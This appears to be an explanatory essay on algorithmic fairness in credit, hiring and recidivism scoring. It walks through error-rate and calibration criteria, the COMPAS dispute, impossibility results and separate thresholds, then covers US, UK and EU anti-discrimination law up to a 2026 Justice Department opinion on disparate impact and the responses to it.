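If the law leaves the burden with claimants, they need a cheaper way to meet it. In *Audits Under Resource, Data, and Access Constraints*, Cen, Karthik and colleagues (2025) propose a way to show that a better model exists without building it. For models of a given size, the *frontier* is the lowest error achievable at each level of disparity. They derive a formula for an upper bound on this frontier, which depends on the size of the model and the amount of training data. A claimant trains as few as seven small models to estimate the unknown numbers in the formula, then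 calculates the bound for a model as large as the firm's. If the firm's model has clearly more error than the bound at the same disparity, a better model was possible.

The firm would have to hand over some test data, a small sample of its training data, and estimates of the model's size and how much data it learned from. It would not have to hand over the model itself, which firms often protect as a trade secret. So far Cen and colleagues have tested the formula only on artificial data, where it still worked when some of its assumptions were false. It also covers only one measure of performance and one of disparity. American courts have said that an alternative can't be speculative, so a judge might not accept a point on a curve in place of a usable model.

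## Equal error rates and scores that mean the same for everyone

A model can be accurate overall and still make most of its mistakes at one group's expense. The lender's first model refuses 56 creditworthy applicants in group A and 112 in group B, although group B has fewer creditworthy applicants. Some researchers think a fair model should make such mistakes at the same rate in each group, while others think its scores should mean the same thing for everyone. A model can do both only in rare cases.

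*Equal error rates* is the constraint that a model make each kind of mistake equally often in every group. Among people who would repay, the lender must refuse the same share of each group:

P(*d* = 0 | *y* = 1, *a* = A) = P(*d* = 0 | *y* = 1, *a* = B).

Among people who would default, it must approve the same share:

P(*d* = 1 | *y* = 0, *a* = A) = P(*d* = 1 | *y* = 0, *a* = B).

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call this pair of conditions *equalized odds*. They also propose a weaker constraint, *equal opportunity*, which keeps only the condition for people who would repay. If the groups repay at different rates, a perfect model still satisfies both constraints but violates demographic parity.

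*Calibration* is the property that a given score means the same probability of the outcome in every group:

P(*y* = 1 | *s* = *k*, *a* = A) = P(*y* = 1 | *s* = *k*, *a* = B) for every score *k*.

A stricter version also requires this probability to equal *k*, so that in each group, 80 percent of the people who score 0.80 repay. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan point out in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that without calibration, a decision-maker has a reason to treat people with the same score differently depending on their group. A similar property for yes-or-no decisions is called *predictive parity*. The lender's refusals have it, because 60 percent of the people it refuses in each group would have defaulted.

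### The dispute over COMPAS

COMPAS is a risk score that Northpointe sold to American courts and jails to predict whether a defendant would commit another crime. It relies on a questionnaire with no question about race. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who had been charged with a new crime within two years. Scores ran from 1 to 10, and ProPublica counted any score above 4, which COMPAS labelled medium or high risk, as a prediction that the defendant would reoffend. The table gives the results from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

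| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Number of defendants | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Share who reoffended | 51% | 39% |
| Of those who did not reoffend, share with a medium or high score | 45% | 23% |
| Of those who reoffended, share with a low score | 28% | 48% |
| Of those with a medium or high score, share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a medium or high score. Among those who did reoffend, white defendants were more likely than Black defendants to have a low score.

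Northpointe replied that ProPublica had chosen the wrong measure. In ProPublica's own figures, a medium or high score was correct about equally often for Black and white defendants. Other researchers added that at each score, the two groups reoffended at about the same rate, so COMPAS was roughly calibrated by race. Both sides were right about their own measure, since ProPublica looked at how COMPAS had scored people who did not reoffend, while Northpointe looked at how many people with a given score reoffended.

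COMPAS was not calibrated by sex. ProPublica found that 61 percent of the men with a high score reoffended, but only 48 percent of the women. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) reports that women who scored 7 reoffended about as often as men who scored 5. Correcting this would require the model to take sex as an input, so calibration can conflict with blindness as well as with equal error rates.

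Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found an important mistake in ProPublica's two-year data files, so the exact percentages, especially the reoffending rates, should be read with some caution. *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction* tries to reconstruct the secret COMPAS formula. It disputes some of ProPublica's claims about what the formula contains and suggests that officials may often have miscalculated people's scores. But the conflict between the two measures does not depend on this dataset.

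### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, explains the conflict with one equation, which uses four quantities for each group. In the lending example they are:

- *p*, the *base rate*, or the share of the group who would default;
- PPV, the *positive predictive value*, or the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted;
- FNR, the *false negative rate*, or the share of defaulters whom the lender approves;
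- FPR, the *false positive rate*, or the share of creditworthy applicants whom the lender refuses.

"Positive" here means that the model predicts a default, which is bad news for the applicant.

In a group of *n* people, *pn* would default, and the lender correctly refuses *pn*(1 − FNR) of them. For every correct refusal there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these gives the number of wrong refusals, and dividing that by the (1 − *p*)*n* people who would repay gives

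FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

The lender's refusals are right 60 percent of the time in both groups, and 30 percent of defaulters slip through in both. Only the base rates differ, at 20 and 40 percent:

Group A: 0.20/0.80 × 0.40/0.60 × 0.70 = 0.117

Group B: 0.40/0.60 × 0.40/0.60 × 0.70 = 0.311

The lender therefore refuses 11.7 percent of creditworthy applicants in group A and 31.1 percent in group B.

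The lender can shift this inequality to a different measure but cannot eliminate it. If it refuses only 11.7 percent of creditworthy applicants in group B, as it does in group A, and keeps 60 percent of its refusals correct, it has to approve 74 percent of group B's defaulters, compared with 30 percent of group A's. If it instead gets better at recognising good borrowers in group B until both error rates match group A's, 80 percent of its refusals in group B would be correct, but still only 60 percent in group A. A refused applicant from group A would then be more likely to have been refused by mistake.

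Predictive parity for refusals is also weaker than calibration. Among the people the lender approves, 7.8 percent of group A and 22.5 percent of group B default. If the lender approves only applicants who score 0.80 or more, and a score of 0.80 means an 80 percent chance of repayment, no more than 20 percent of approved applicants in either group should default. So this lender's scores must be too high for some people in group B.

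Kleinberg and colleagues prove a similar result for the scores themselves. They consider three conditions:

1. The scores are calibrated in the stricter sense.
2. People who would have the predicted outcome get the same average score in each group.
3. People who would not have it get the same average score in each group.

All three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly.

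The reason takes only a few lines. Let each score be an estimated risk of default, and let *u* be the average score of the people who would default and *v* the average score of those who would repay. If the scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its default rate:

*p* · *u* + (1 − *p*) · *v* = *p*, which rearranges to *p*/(1 − *p*) = *v*/(1 − *u*).

If *u* and *v* are the same in both groups, the right-hand side is the same, so *p* must also be the same. The only exception is when *u* equals 1, which makes the division impossible. Every defaulter then has a score of 1, and *v* has to be 0, so the predictions are perfect.

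When base rates are equal, a model can satisfy all three conditions, but it won't necessarily do so. Giving everyone the same score could satisfy them, but would be useless to a lender. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that coming close to all three conditions requires coming close to one of the exceptions. The theorem covers any method of assigning scores, so replacing the model with a human expert would not help. Nielsen and Stewart (2024) propose Spanning, a weaker condition related to calibration. It can hold together with equal error rates in realistic cases, but helps only people who would accept less than calibration.

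### Which measure the law requires

The main anti-discrimination statutes don't name any of these measures. Title VII, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, Britain's Equality Act and the EU directives don't set a permitted gap in error rates or require calibrated scores.

Scholars later matched the measures to legal doctrines, but the fit is only approximate. Blindness corresponds to the ban on direct discrimination. Selection rates matter at the first stage of an indirect discrimination claim, although Raghavan and Kim (2024) stress in *Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* that the four-fifths rule is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination.

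Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that the law is best served by a different standard, in which a decision-maker estimates each person's risk as accurately as possible and then applies the same threshold to everyone. They consider any remaining disparity justified, because changing the threshold for some people would sacrifice the decision's purpose. This is a reasonable account of what business necessity is for, but it would not settle a case, because a court could still ask whether the model predicts the right outcome, unlike the health model that predicted cost, and whether an equally useful model would produce less disparity.

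Error rates and calibration seem most useful as evidence about justification. An employer would struggle to call a test job-related if its scores predicted men's performance but not women's. Chouldechova notes that calibration is a widely accepted standard for judging whether educational and psychological tests are free from bias, but that standard comes from the testing profession and is not in Title VII.

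Bambauer and Zarsky complain in *Fair-Enough AI* that frameworks for governing AI offer little guidance on choosing between competing versions of fairness. They also say that many policy documents criticise a tool for one kind of unfairness without considering what an alternative design would do. A developer who has to choose a measure therefore needs a moral argument for it.

### Hellman's case for looking at errors

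In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, Hellman (2020) argues that the two sides in the COMPAS dispute were not offering rival accounts of fairness. Predictive parity concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant with a high score. Fairness usually concerns what the judge should do, which also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. Detaining someone who would not have reoffended harms that person, while releasing someone who then reoffends harms others.

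She therefore looks at the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate. On ProPublica's figures, it was about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. COMPAS's errors tended to be too harsh on Black defendants and too lenient on white defendants. The lender's ratios are 1.0 for group B and 0.4 for group A.

Hellman treats unequal ratios as a reason to suspect a problem, such as bias in the data or a model that compounds an earlier injustice, rather than as unfair in themselves. Records of reoffending, for example, are really records of arrests. She recalls *Craig v. Boren* (1976), in which Oklahoma defended a law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state pointed to young men's higher arrest rate for drunk driving. Justice William Brennan doubted the figures, because police might arrest a reckless young man but escort a young woman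 home.

### Why error rates can mislead

Corbett-Davies and Goel think error rates reflect the mix of people in a group more than how a decision-maker treats them. A threshold rule treats people with the same estimated risk alike, and the most direct test of unfair treatment is what happens to people close to the threshold. Error rates also count everyone far from it, which creates the problem of *infra-marginality*. If one group has more high-risk members, more of its members will fall above the threshold, including some who would never have reoffended.

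The false positive rate can be misleading because it can fall without making anyone better off. Suppose 100 defendants from one group would not reoffend if released, and a court detains 40 of them before trial. The false positive rate is 40 percent. Police then start arresting members of the group for minor drug offences, and they arrest another 100 people who would not reoffend. The court releases all of them until trial. The false positive rate falls to 20 percent, but the court still detains the original 40 people, and 100 more have been arrested.

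Equalising error rates can also cause harm. In the Broward County data, 21 percent of Black defendants and 12 percent of white defendants were arrested again for violent crimes. Suppose a court considers it right to detain anyone with at least a 25 percent risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel calculate that the best way to equalise false positive rates would be to use a threshold of 17 percent for white defendants and 31 percent for Black defendants. The court would then jail some white defendants who posed a lower risk than some of the Black defendants it released. Since people often commit violent crimes against members of their own community, Black residents might suffer much of the harm from the more lenient threshold.

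This argument weakens Hellman's test. A court that applies one threshold to everyone gives each kind of mistake the same weight in both groups, yet the groups' error ratios will usually differ. But the argument depends on the risk estimates being sound and on detention harming everyone equally. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge that arrest data may overstate minority defendants' risk and that differences in harm could justify different thresholds.

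They also warn against relying on calibration. Suppose a bank scores applicants only by postcode, and Black and white residents of each postcode default equally often. The scores are then calibrated by race. If Black applicants mostly live in postcodes with high default rates, the bank can refuse nearly all of them, including many whose income and credit history would have shown that they could repay. Checking calibration would not reveal that the bank had ignored this information.

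More accurate predictions can partly ease this conflict. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proves that, within a margin, the degree of infra-marginality falls as a classifier becomes more accurate. Hellman also recommends improving accuracy, because a model that makes fewer mistakes has fewer to distribute unfairly. But greater accuracy does not always make error rates more equal. Corbett-Davies and Goel show that a developer could equalise false positive rates in the Broward data by worsening predictions about Black defendants until they were barely better than guesses.

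People's views of unequal performance seem to depend on what they believe caused it. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to rate hypothetical cancer-detection models. When participants had no information about each group, or knew that separate models worked equally well for both, they preferred equal accuracy. When separate models worked better for one group, participants often thought it fairer for a joint model to keep that difference. The researchers recruited mainly through MIT mailing lists, student dormitories and online data science groups, so the wider public might answer differently. They also asked only about accuracy, not about which group bears which kind of error.

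### People and coins

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, examines eleven statistical criteria and argues that none, except perhaps calibration, is necessary for a prediction to be fair. He argues from an example in which people toss coins that have different chances of landing heads.

In a simplified version of Hedden's example, with invented numbers, people in two rooms each hold a coin labelled with its chance of landing heads. In the first room, ten coins have a 90 percent chance and ten have a 10 percent chance. In the second, ten have a 60 percent chance and ten have a 40 percent chance. An algorithm predicts heads if the labelled chance is above 50 percent. Nobody could predict better, and the algorithm treats identical coins identically in both rooms. The expected result in each room is ten heads and ten tails, so the base rates are equal. But the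 false positive rate is 10 percent in the first room and 40 percent in the second, because the second room's coins are harder to predict. Hedden's own example violates all the criteria except calibration at once.

The example makes a strong case that unequal error rates aren't always unfair, but it is less clear whether this carries over to people. *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023) summarises a paper she wrote with three colleagues, which argues that morally different kinds of prediction need different fairness constraints. A coin's label gives that coin's own chance of landing heads, but a lender estimates someone's risk from how other, similar people behaved. Unlike in the coin example, where nobody is to blame for the errors, a lender is partly responsible for its extra mistakes about a group if that group is harder to predict because the lender collected too little information about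 it.

Hedden's exception for calibration is also open to question. Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias* that people don't think a lack of calibration makes ordinary hiring unfairly biased, and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. A score also can't be calibrated for every group someone belongs to unless it predicts perfectly. A 50-year-old Black woman, for example, belongs to groups defined by age, race and sex, and to every combination of them. COMPAS scores were roughly calibrated by race but not by sex.

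The disagreement is narrower than it first appears, because Hardt and colleagues and Hellman treat unequal error rates as a reason to investigate, not as proof of unfairness, and Hedden says his argument leaves room for this. Hardt and colleagues also prove that a test based only on groups, scores and outcomes cannot always show what a score relies on. In their example, one lender's score relies on race, or on something that merely reveals it, while another's relies on wealth, which actually determines repayment. The two lenders can have identical records of groups, scores and outcomes, so to tell them apart an investigator needs to know what the inputs mean and how they affect repayment.

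### Separate thresholds

Hardt and colleagues propose a way to equalise error rates without retraining the model. The lender keeps its scores but sets a separate threshold for each group, *t*_A and *t*_B, and approves applicants whose score *s* is at least their group's threshold.

To satisfy equal opportunity, the lender works out what share of creditworthy people it would approve in each group at every possible threshold. It then picks the most profitable pair of thresholds that gives the same share in both groups. In the running example, the lender approves 88 percent of creditworthy applicants in group A and 69 percent in group B. It could equalise these shares by lowering *t*_B until it approved 70 more creditworthy people from group B, though it would also approve more defaulters. It could also equalise them by raising *t*_A until it refused about 93 more creditworthy people from group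 A, which would be levelling down. Both options satisfy the definition equally well, as do the many pairs in between, so the lender chooses among them by profit.

Equalized odds is harder to achieve because the lender must approve the same share of defaulters in each group, as well as the same share of repayers. Often a single threshold per group can't do this except by approving everyone or no one. The lender then needs two thresholds for a group, approving everyone above the higher one, refusing everyone below the lower one, and deciding at random in between. Randomizing makes decisions about the more predictable group less accurate, so that their error rates match ones the lender can also achieve for the less predictable group.

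Hardt and colleagues tested this on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, for a hypothetical lender that breaks even on borrowers with an 82 percent chance of not defaulting. The table shows the share of the maximum profit the lender would keep under each rule.

| Rule | Share of maximum profit |
|---|---:|
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalized odds | 80.2% |
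| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

With one threshold for everyone, Black applicants who would not default were much less likely to qualify than white or Asian applicants who would not default. Requiring equal opportunity removed that gap and reduced profit by about 7 percent. The exact costs depend on this dataset, which defined default as falling at least 90 days behind on any account. That is much more common than defaulting on a particular new loan.

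The best argument for the method is that it gives lenders a reason to collect better information. A lender that has poor information about a small group and uses a single threshold may refuse many of the group's good borrowers, and it loses little by doing so. Equal opportunity makes the lender approve those borrowers anyway and absorb the extra defaults, which better information would reduce. Hardt and colleagues describe this as moving the burden of uncertainty from the applicants to the lender. They recommend adjusting thresholds only after investing in better inputs and more data.

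Separate thresholds conflict with blindness. If *t*_A is 0.80 and *t*_B is 0.70, an applicant who scores 0.75 gets a loan in group B but not in group A, so changing *a* while holding *x* fixed changes *d*. A developer can avoid using group membership in the final decision by constraining error rates during training, as the reductions approach does for approval rates. But Corbett-Davies and Goel report that the most useful rule with equal false positive rates has separate thresholds. A blind model will therefore usually be less accurate than one with separate thresholds for the same degree of equality. This difference in accuracy does not settle whether a law permits separate thresholds.

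### When there are not enough places

Many decision-makers lack the capacity to lower a threshold, even when doing so would be fairer. A hospital has a fixed number of beds, and an employer can interview only so many people. For such cases, Singh, Kalita and Singh (2026), in *Operationalizing Fairness*, propose a method that uses a single threshold for everyone, because they consider separate thresholds for different groups unlawful in fields such as employment and credit. The method finds the threshold that best balances missed cases, false alarms and the gap between groups. If that threshold would select more people than there are places, the method raises it until the number fits.

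Across 9,000 combinations of settings, the number of places determined the final threshold 80.8 percent of the time, and in those cases the weight given to equality made no difference. The share fell from 99 percent when there was room for a tenth of the people to 42 percent when there was room for four-tenths.

With places for a quarter of the people, the method found between 41 and 70 percent of those who really were high-risk, depending on the dataset. A version of equalized odds found about 25 percent, no better than a lottery. The poor result is probably due more to that version than to the constraint, because the method that Hardt and colleagues describe should beat a lottery even with limited places, if the score has some predictive value in every group. The single threshold also left large gaps between the two groups in the share of high-risk people it found, 25 percentage points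 in the income data and 32 points in the COMPAS data.

Giving equality more weight narrowed the average gap between groups in the COMPAS data from 19.5 to 16.4 points, but the share of high-risk people found fell from 33 to 26 percent. Adding places worked better. Raising capacity from 10 to 30 percent increased the average share found across all the datasets from 26 to 53 percent and narrowed the average gap from 14 to 12 points.

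## May a model take race or sex into account to correct a disparity?

Setting separate thresholds, weighting training records and searching for a less discriminatory model all require knowing which group people belong to and acting on it. Yet the ban on direct discrimination is meant to keep group membership out of decisions. A lender that never looks at race can't find out that its model refuses one group far more often. If it looks and then changes the model, the people who do worse under the new one may accuse the lender of discriminating against them.

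The lender with 1,200 applicants could choose between two equally accurate models, and the second approved 30 more people from group B and 30 fewer from group A than the first. Suppose the groups are racial and the lender adopts the second model because its disparity is smaller. American lawyers disagree about whether the 30 people from group A have a legal complaint.

### Four uses of group membership

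| Use | What the lender does | Could changing only an applicant's group change the decision? |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring disparity | Compares approval rates of 76.7 and 53.3 percent | No |
| Choosing among models | Picks the blind model with an impact ratio of 0.81 over the one with 0.70 | No |
| Shaping training | Weights past records by group, then fits a model that doesn't receive the group | No |
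| Treating applicants differently | Approves group A at a score of 0.80 and group B at 0.70 | Yes |

Only separate thresholds fail the but-for test for an individual applicant, because with the other uses the finished model never receives *a*.

But American courts also ask why someone adopted a neutral rule. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, a woman challenged a state law that preferred military veterans for public jobs when almost all veterans were men. The Supreme Court upheld the law because the state had adopted it in spite of its effect on women, not because of that effect. A refused applicant from group A could use this reasoning against the lender, which adopted the second model because of its effect on the racial balance. Race influenced which model scored him, although his own race made no difference to his score. Much of the dispute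 over choosing and training models is about whether that influence is enough to count as discrimination.

### The New Haven firefighters

In 2003 the city of New Haven, Connecticut, held exams for promotion to captain and lieutenant in its fire department. On the captain's exam, 64 percent of white candidates passed, compared with 37.5 percent of Black and Hispanic candidates, an impact ratio of 0.59. No Black candidate for either rank scored high enough for the vacant posts. The city threw out the results because it feared a disparate impact suit. White and Hispanic firefighters who had done well, including Frank Ricci, then sued.

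In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the firefighters, holding that the city engaged in disparate treatment when it discarded the exam results because of the candidates' race. An employer may do this only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" for believing it would otherwise lose a disparate impact case. The pass rates alone were not enough, and the Court found no strong evidence that the exams were unrelated to the job or that the city had refused an equally good alternative.

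New Haven was free to compare pass rates by race, but it broke the law by discarding the results because of them after candidates had already studied for the exam and taken it. The majority said that before giving a test, an employer may consider how to design it so that everyone has a fair opportunity regardless of race. Comparing models before launch and adjusting how a model learns both seem to count as design in this sense. An employer that discards its model's scores halfway through a hiring round because it dislikes the racial results is much closer to New Haven's position.

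Firms often find a disparity in a model they already use and want to replace the model for future applicants. Pauline Kim, a law professor, argued in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) that *Ricci* leaves employers free to do this. The change upsets nobody's settled expectations, because future applicants have not yet been scored.

*Ricci* is much less helpful to a firm that wants separate thresholds. The firm would need the strong basis in evidence, and in hiring even that would probably not be enough, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

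### The Harvard ruling

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court struck down admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina that took applicants' race into account. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that places are limited, so an advantage for some applicants because of their race is a disadvantage for others. The programmes also had no measurable goals and no end date. Applicants may still write about how race has affected their lives, but a university must credit them for qualities such as courage, not for their race.

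The ruling interprets the Constitution, which binds public bodies, and Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organisations that receive federal money. It does not directly govern private lenders or employers. But Justice Neil Gorsuch pointed out in a separate opinion that Title VII uses similar language, and people challenging corporate diversity programmes have since relied on the ruling.

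Separate racial thresholds look even more vulnerable than Harvard's programme. Harvard said it considered race as one factor among many, whereas a lower threshold gives every member of a group the same fixed advantage. The Court had already rejected a similar policy in 2003, under which the University of Michigan added 20 points to some applicants' scores because of their race.

The ruling doesn't prohibit measuring disparities after decisions are made. But the Court criticized Harvard because its admissions committee tracked the racial make-up of the class while still choosing it, and because each group's share hardly changed from year to year. Meta's system for housing adverts also tracked group totals and adjusted its results in response. A college that used such a system to choose students would have trouble distinguishing its case from Harvard's.

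The ruling's effect on choosing and training blind models is harder to judge. Roberts warned that universities cannot do indirectly what they cannot do directly, and a claimant could argue that training a model to reward traits common in group B is an indirect way of favoring that group. But in 2024 the Court declined to hear a challenge to race-neutral admissions rules that a selective high school in Virginia had adopted partly to make its intake more diverse. That left in place a lower court's decision for the school, though a refusal to hear a case sets no precedent, and Justice Samuel Alito dissented.

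### Is a corrected model a racial preference?

Daniel Ho and Alice Xiang anticipated much of this in *Affirmative Algorithms* (2020), where they argued that courts would probably treat many techniques for making models fairer as affirmative action. The university admissions cases of the time required individual consideration and ruled out fixed numerical weights for race, which is a problem for a method that works by assigning weights.

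They proposed relying instead on cases about government contracts, in which courts have sometimes accepted explicit, numerical preferences when a public body could show that it was remedying discrimination for which it was responsible. The correction then has to match the body's share of the blame. Suppose a city-owned lender has an approval gap of 23.3 points, and a study traces 6 of those points to the lender's own past discrimination. The lender might be allowed to correct those 6 points by approving 36 more of the 600 applicants in group B. It could not correct the other 17.3 points, even if someone else's injustice caused them.

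The Harvard ruling does not forbid this, since it still allows remedies for specific past discrimination that broke the law. But the study would be difficult. Few lenders could reliably estimate how much of a disparity they caused, for the same reasons that few could estimate how race affects each input to a model.

In *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022), Kim argues that a court should ask whether a particular use of race discriminates against anyone before it looks for a justification, because the law on affirmative action applies only if it does. Building a model involves many choices, and there is no neutral version for fairness measures to distort. A developer that notices its records describe Black applicants poorly and collects better ones has taken race into account without wronging white applicants. Similarly, the 30 people in group A had no right to the lender's first model.

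The argument about better records seems right, but the point about rights is weaker than it looks. If an employer has two equally good tests and picks one because more white applicants pass it, that is plainly discrimination, even though no Black applicant had a right to the other test. Kim's position therefore needs some reason to treat reducing a disparity differently from creating one. Title VII provides such a reason, because an employer can lose a disparate impact case by refusing an alternative that works as well with less disparity. If adopting the alternative to reduce the disparity were also unlawful, an employer that knew about it could break the law whether it adopted the alternative or refused it.

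### Positive action in Britain and the EU

British law calls measures to help a disadvantaged group *positive action*, and the Equality Act 2010 permits some of them. An organisation may take proportionate steps if it reasonably thinks that people who share a protected characteristic suffer a disadvantage connected to it, have different needs or are under-represented. In 2020, for example, the UK Supreme Court upheld a policy under which a small housing association in Hackney, London, in practice let its homes only to Orthodox Jewish families, who had particular difficulty finding suitable housing.

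The rule is stricter for hiring and promotion. An employer may prefer a candidate from a disadvantaged or under-represented group only if that candidate is as qualified as the competing candidate, and it may not have a policy of always doing so. The preference must also be proportionate. An employer that uses a model will rarely see an exact tie, because a model can score one applicant 0.812 and the next 0.809. It could reasonably treat scores as equal when the difference is smaller than the model's margin of error, but treating a wide range of scores as equal would be risky. Cheshire Police treated 127 candidates as equally suitable after their interviews and then gave preference to some with protected characteristics. In 2019 a tribunal found that the candidates were not equally suitable, so the force had discriminated against Matthew Furlong, a white heterosexual man.

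EU law also allows preferences between equally qualified candidates, within limits that the Court of Justice set in three employment cases. In *Kalanke* (1995), it rejected a German rule that automatically preferred equally qualified women where women were under-represented. In *Marschall* (1997), it accepted a similar rule because a man could still get the job for reasons specific to him. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), it rejected a Swedish rule that preferred a sufficiently qualified woman to a better-qualified man. A separate threshold for women would resemble the Swedish rule, since it could select a woman over a man with a higher score.

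The US Supreme Court went further in *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987). A California agency had promoted a woman with an interview score of 73 over a man with 75, when women held none of its 238 skilled craft jobs. The Court allowed the promotion because sex was one factor in a flexible plan. Congress's ban on adjusting test scores came four years later.

In Britain, the lender that chose the second model might not need to rely on the rules on positive action, because a blind model treats applicants with the same *x* alike. A claimant would have to persuade a court that choosing the model was itself less favourable treatment.

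### The Justice Department's opinion of June 2026

In April 2025 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14281. The order directed agencies to eliminate the doctrine of disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, an article from the consumer law organisation NCLC. Eliminating the doctrine was hardest in employment, because Congress wrote it into Title VII in 1991. In February 2026 Andrea Lucas, who chairs the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), asked the Justice Department whether those provisions were constitutional as her agency interpreted them. The department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that they were not.

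The argument begins with the principle that the government may not discriminate by race or make others do so. The Office takes this to cover pressure and encouragement as well as orders.

Its next premise is that liability for unequal effects does create such pressure. Nearly every job requirement affects some group more than others, the Office argues, so employers are almost always open to a claim and can protect themselves by managing the racial makeup of their workforce. New Haven is its main example. The Office adds that even a neutral measure is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. On that view, the lender discriminated against group A when it chose the second model because its disparity was smaller, even though that model was blind to group membership.

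The Office concludes that Title VII survives only if courts read it narrowly, treating disparate impact as a way to "smoke out" employers who probably meant to discriminate. The phrase comes from Justice Antonin Scalia's separate opinion in *Ricci*. The Office relies heavily on *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court confined part of the Voting Rights Act to circumstances that strongly suggest intentional discrimination.

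To get there, the Office makes three corrections to the way that the EEOC has applied the law.

The biggest change is that an employer could establish business necessity just by showing that a practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. The Office presumes that aptitude tests, criminal background checks, SAT scores and high-school graduation requirements are related to the job. But the Supreme Court struck down a diploma requirement and aptitude tests in *Griggs*, and Congress said in 1991 that it wanted to restore the idea of business necessity from *Griggs* and other decisions before 1989. A hiring model that predicted managers' ratings slightly better than chance would easily meet the Office's standard.

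The Office also objects to the evidence the Uniform Guidelines require. It counts 34 items of documentation that are essential under the Guidelines when an employer defends a test by showing that it predicts performance. This is a fair complaint about the burden on a small employer using an ordinary test, but it has less force for learned models, because developers already collect much of this information when they build and test them.

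Another correction requires strict proof of causation. The worker must identify a specific practice and show that it, rather than outside factors or the employer's other practices, caused the disparity. A worker with access to the model can show exactly whom it rejects, but it is harder to decide what counts as an outside factor. If one group scores lower because its members went to worse schools, an employer could argue that the schools caused the disparity and the model only recorded it, just as Duke Power could have argued about its diploma rule.

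Finally, the worker must prove that an alternative would produce less disparity and work equally well, taking its cost and other burdens into account. The claim fails if the alternative's cost or effectiveness is "reasonably debatable". Upstart's Model 2 narrowed the racial gap but did slightly worse on the company's chosen measure, so it would be very unlikely to meet this standard. The lender's second model might meet it, since it performs as well as the first. Because developers can often find equally accurate models with different disparities, learned models may be among the few practices that remain open to challenge even on the Office's reading.

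That exposes a conflict within the opinion. The Office says that refusing an equally effective alternative can suggest an intention to discriminate. But if the employer adopts the alternative to reduce a racial disparity, its purpose is to change the racial balance, which the Office also calls intentional discrimination. An employer could avoid this conflict by finding another reason to prefer the alternative, but there may not be one if the two models differ only in their disparity.

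The Office says that disparate impact law protects majority groups equally, so men could challenge a hiring model that disadvantaged them. Its opinion does not cover older workers' disparate impact claims under the separate law on age discrimination, because classifications by age are not as constitutionally suspect as those by race.

### The replies

Kim and Olatunde Johnson, a law professor at Columbia University, published a response in November. They argue in the abstract, which appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), that the Office misdescribes how the doctrine works. They say that Title VII does not require racial proportionality, because an employer can justify a disparity, and that the opinion provides no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate. They also accuse the Office of ignoring decades of Supreme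 Court decisions that applied and upheld the standard.

They are right that the evidence is thin. New Haven discarded test results because of race when it feared liability, but it lost in court because Title VII already forbids that. The Office of Legal Counsel answers that the loss proves its point, since the incentive was strong enough to make the city break the law when it faced no real liability. But one case cannot show how often employers react this way.

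The behaviour of American lenders is some evidence that disparate-impact liability does not push firms towards quotas. Regulation B recognised disparate impact for decades, yet Black, Bogen and colleagues found that many lenders kept racial data away from the people who built their models, and that some refused to give up any accuracy to reduce a disparity. Employers may respond differently, particularly those that use simple tests and can't afford to validate them.

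The Office's account of precedent is also strained. In *Griggs* the Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power without finding any intent to discriminate. The Office replies that the company's conduct made intent a serious risk. That suspicion is plausible, but the Court said that Congress was concerned with the consequences of employment practices and not just the motives behind them. In its 2015 housing decision, the Court approved disparate impact claims with safeguards, though it warned that liability based solely on a statistical disparity would raise serious constitutional questions.

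The Office's best argument is that the Court may be changing its mind. *Callais* shows that the current justices will narrow a civil rights law focused on results when they think it encourages decisions based on race. The Court has never decided whether Title VII's disparate impact provisions are constitutional, and in *Ricci* it expressly avoided a closely related question.

The September 2026 *Multistate Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections*, from the attorneys general of Massachusetts and 13 other states, calls disparate impact a longstanding and constitutional tool. They too say that it can reveal hidden intent, but they think it should also remove unjustified barriers that nobody intended. They recommend collecting data as one way for organisations to check that their practices are fair. They stress that neither the president nor federal agencies can rewrite laws passed by Congress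 or use an executive order to change state law.

### What the opinion changes

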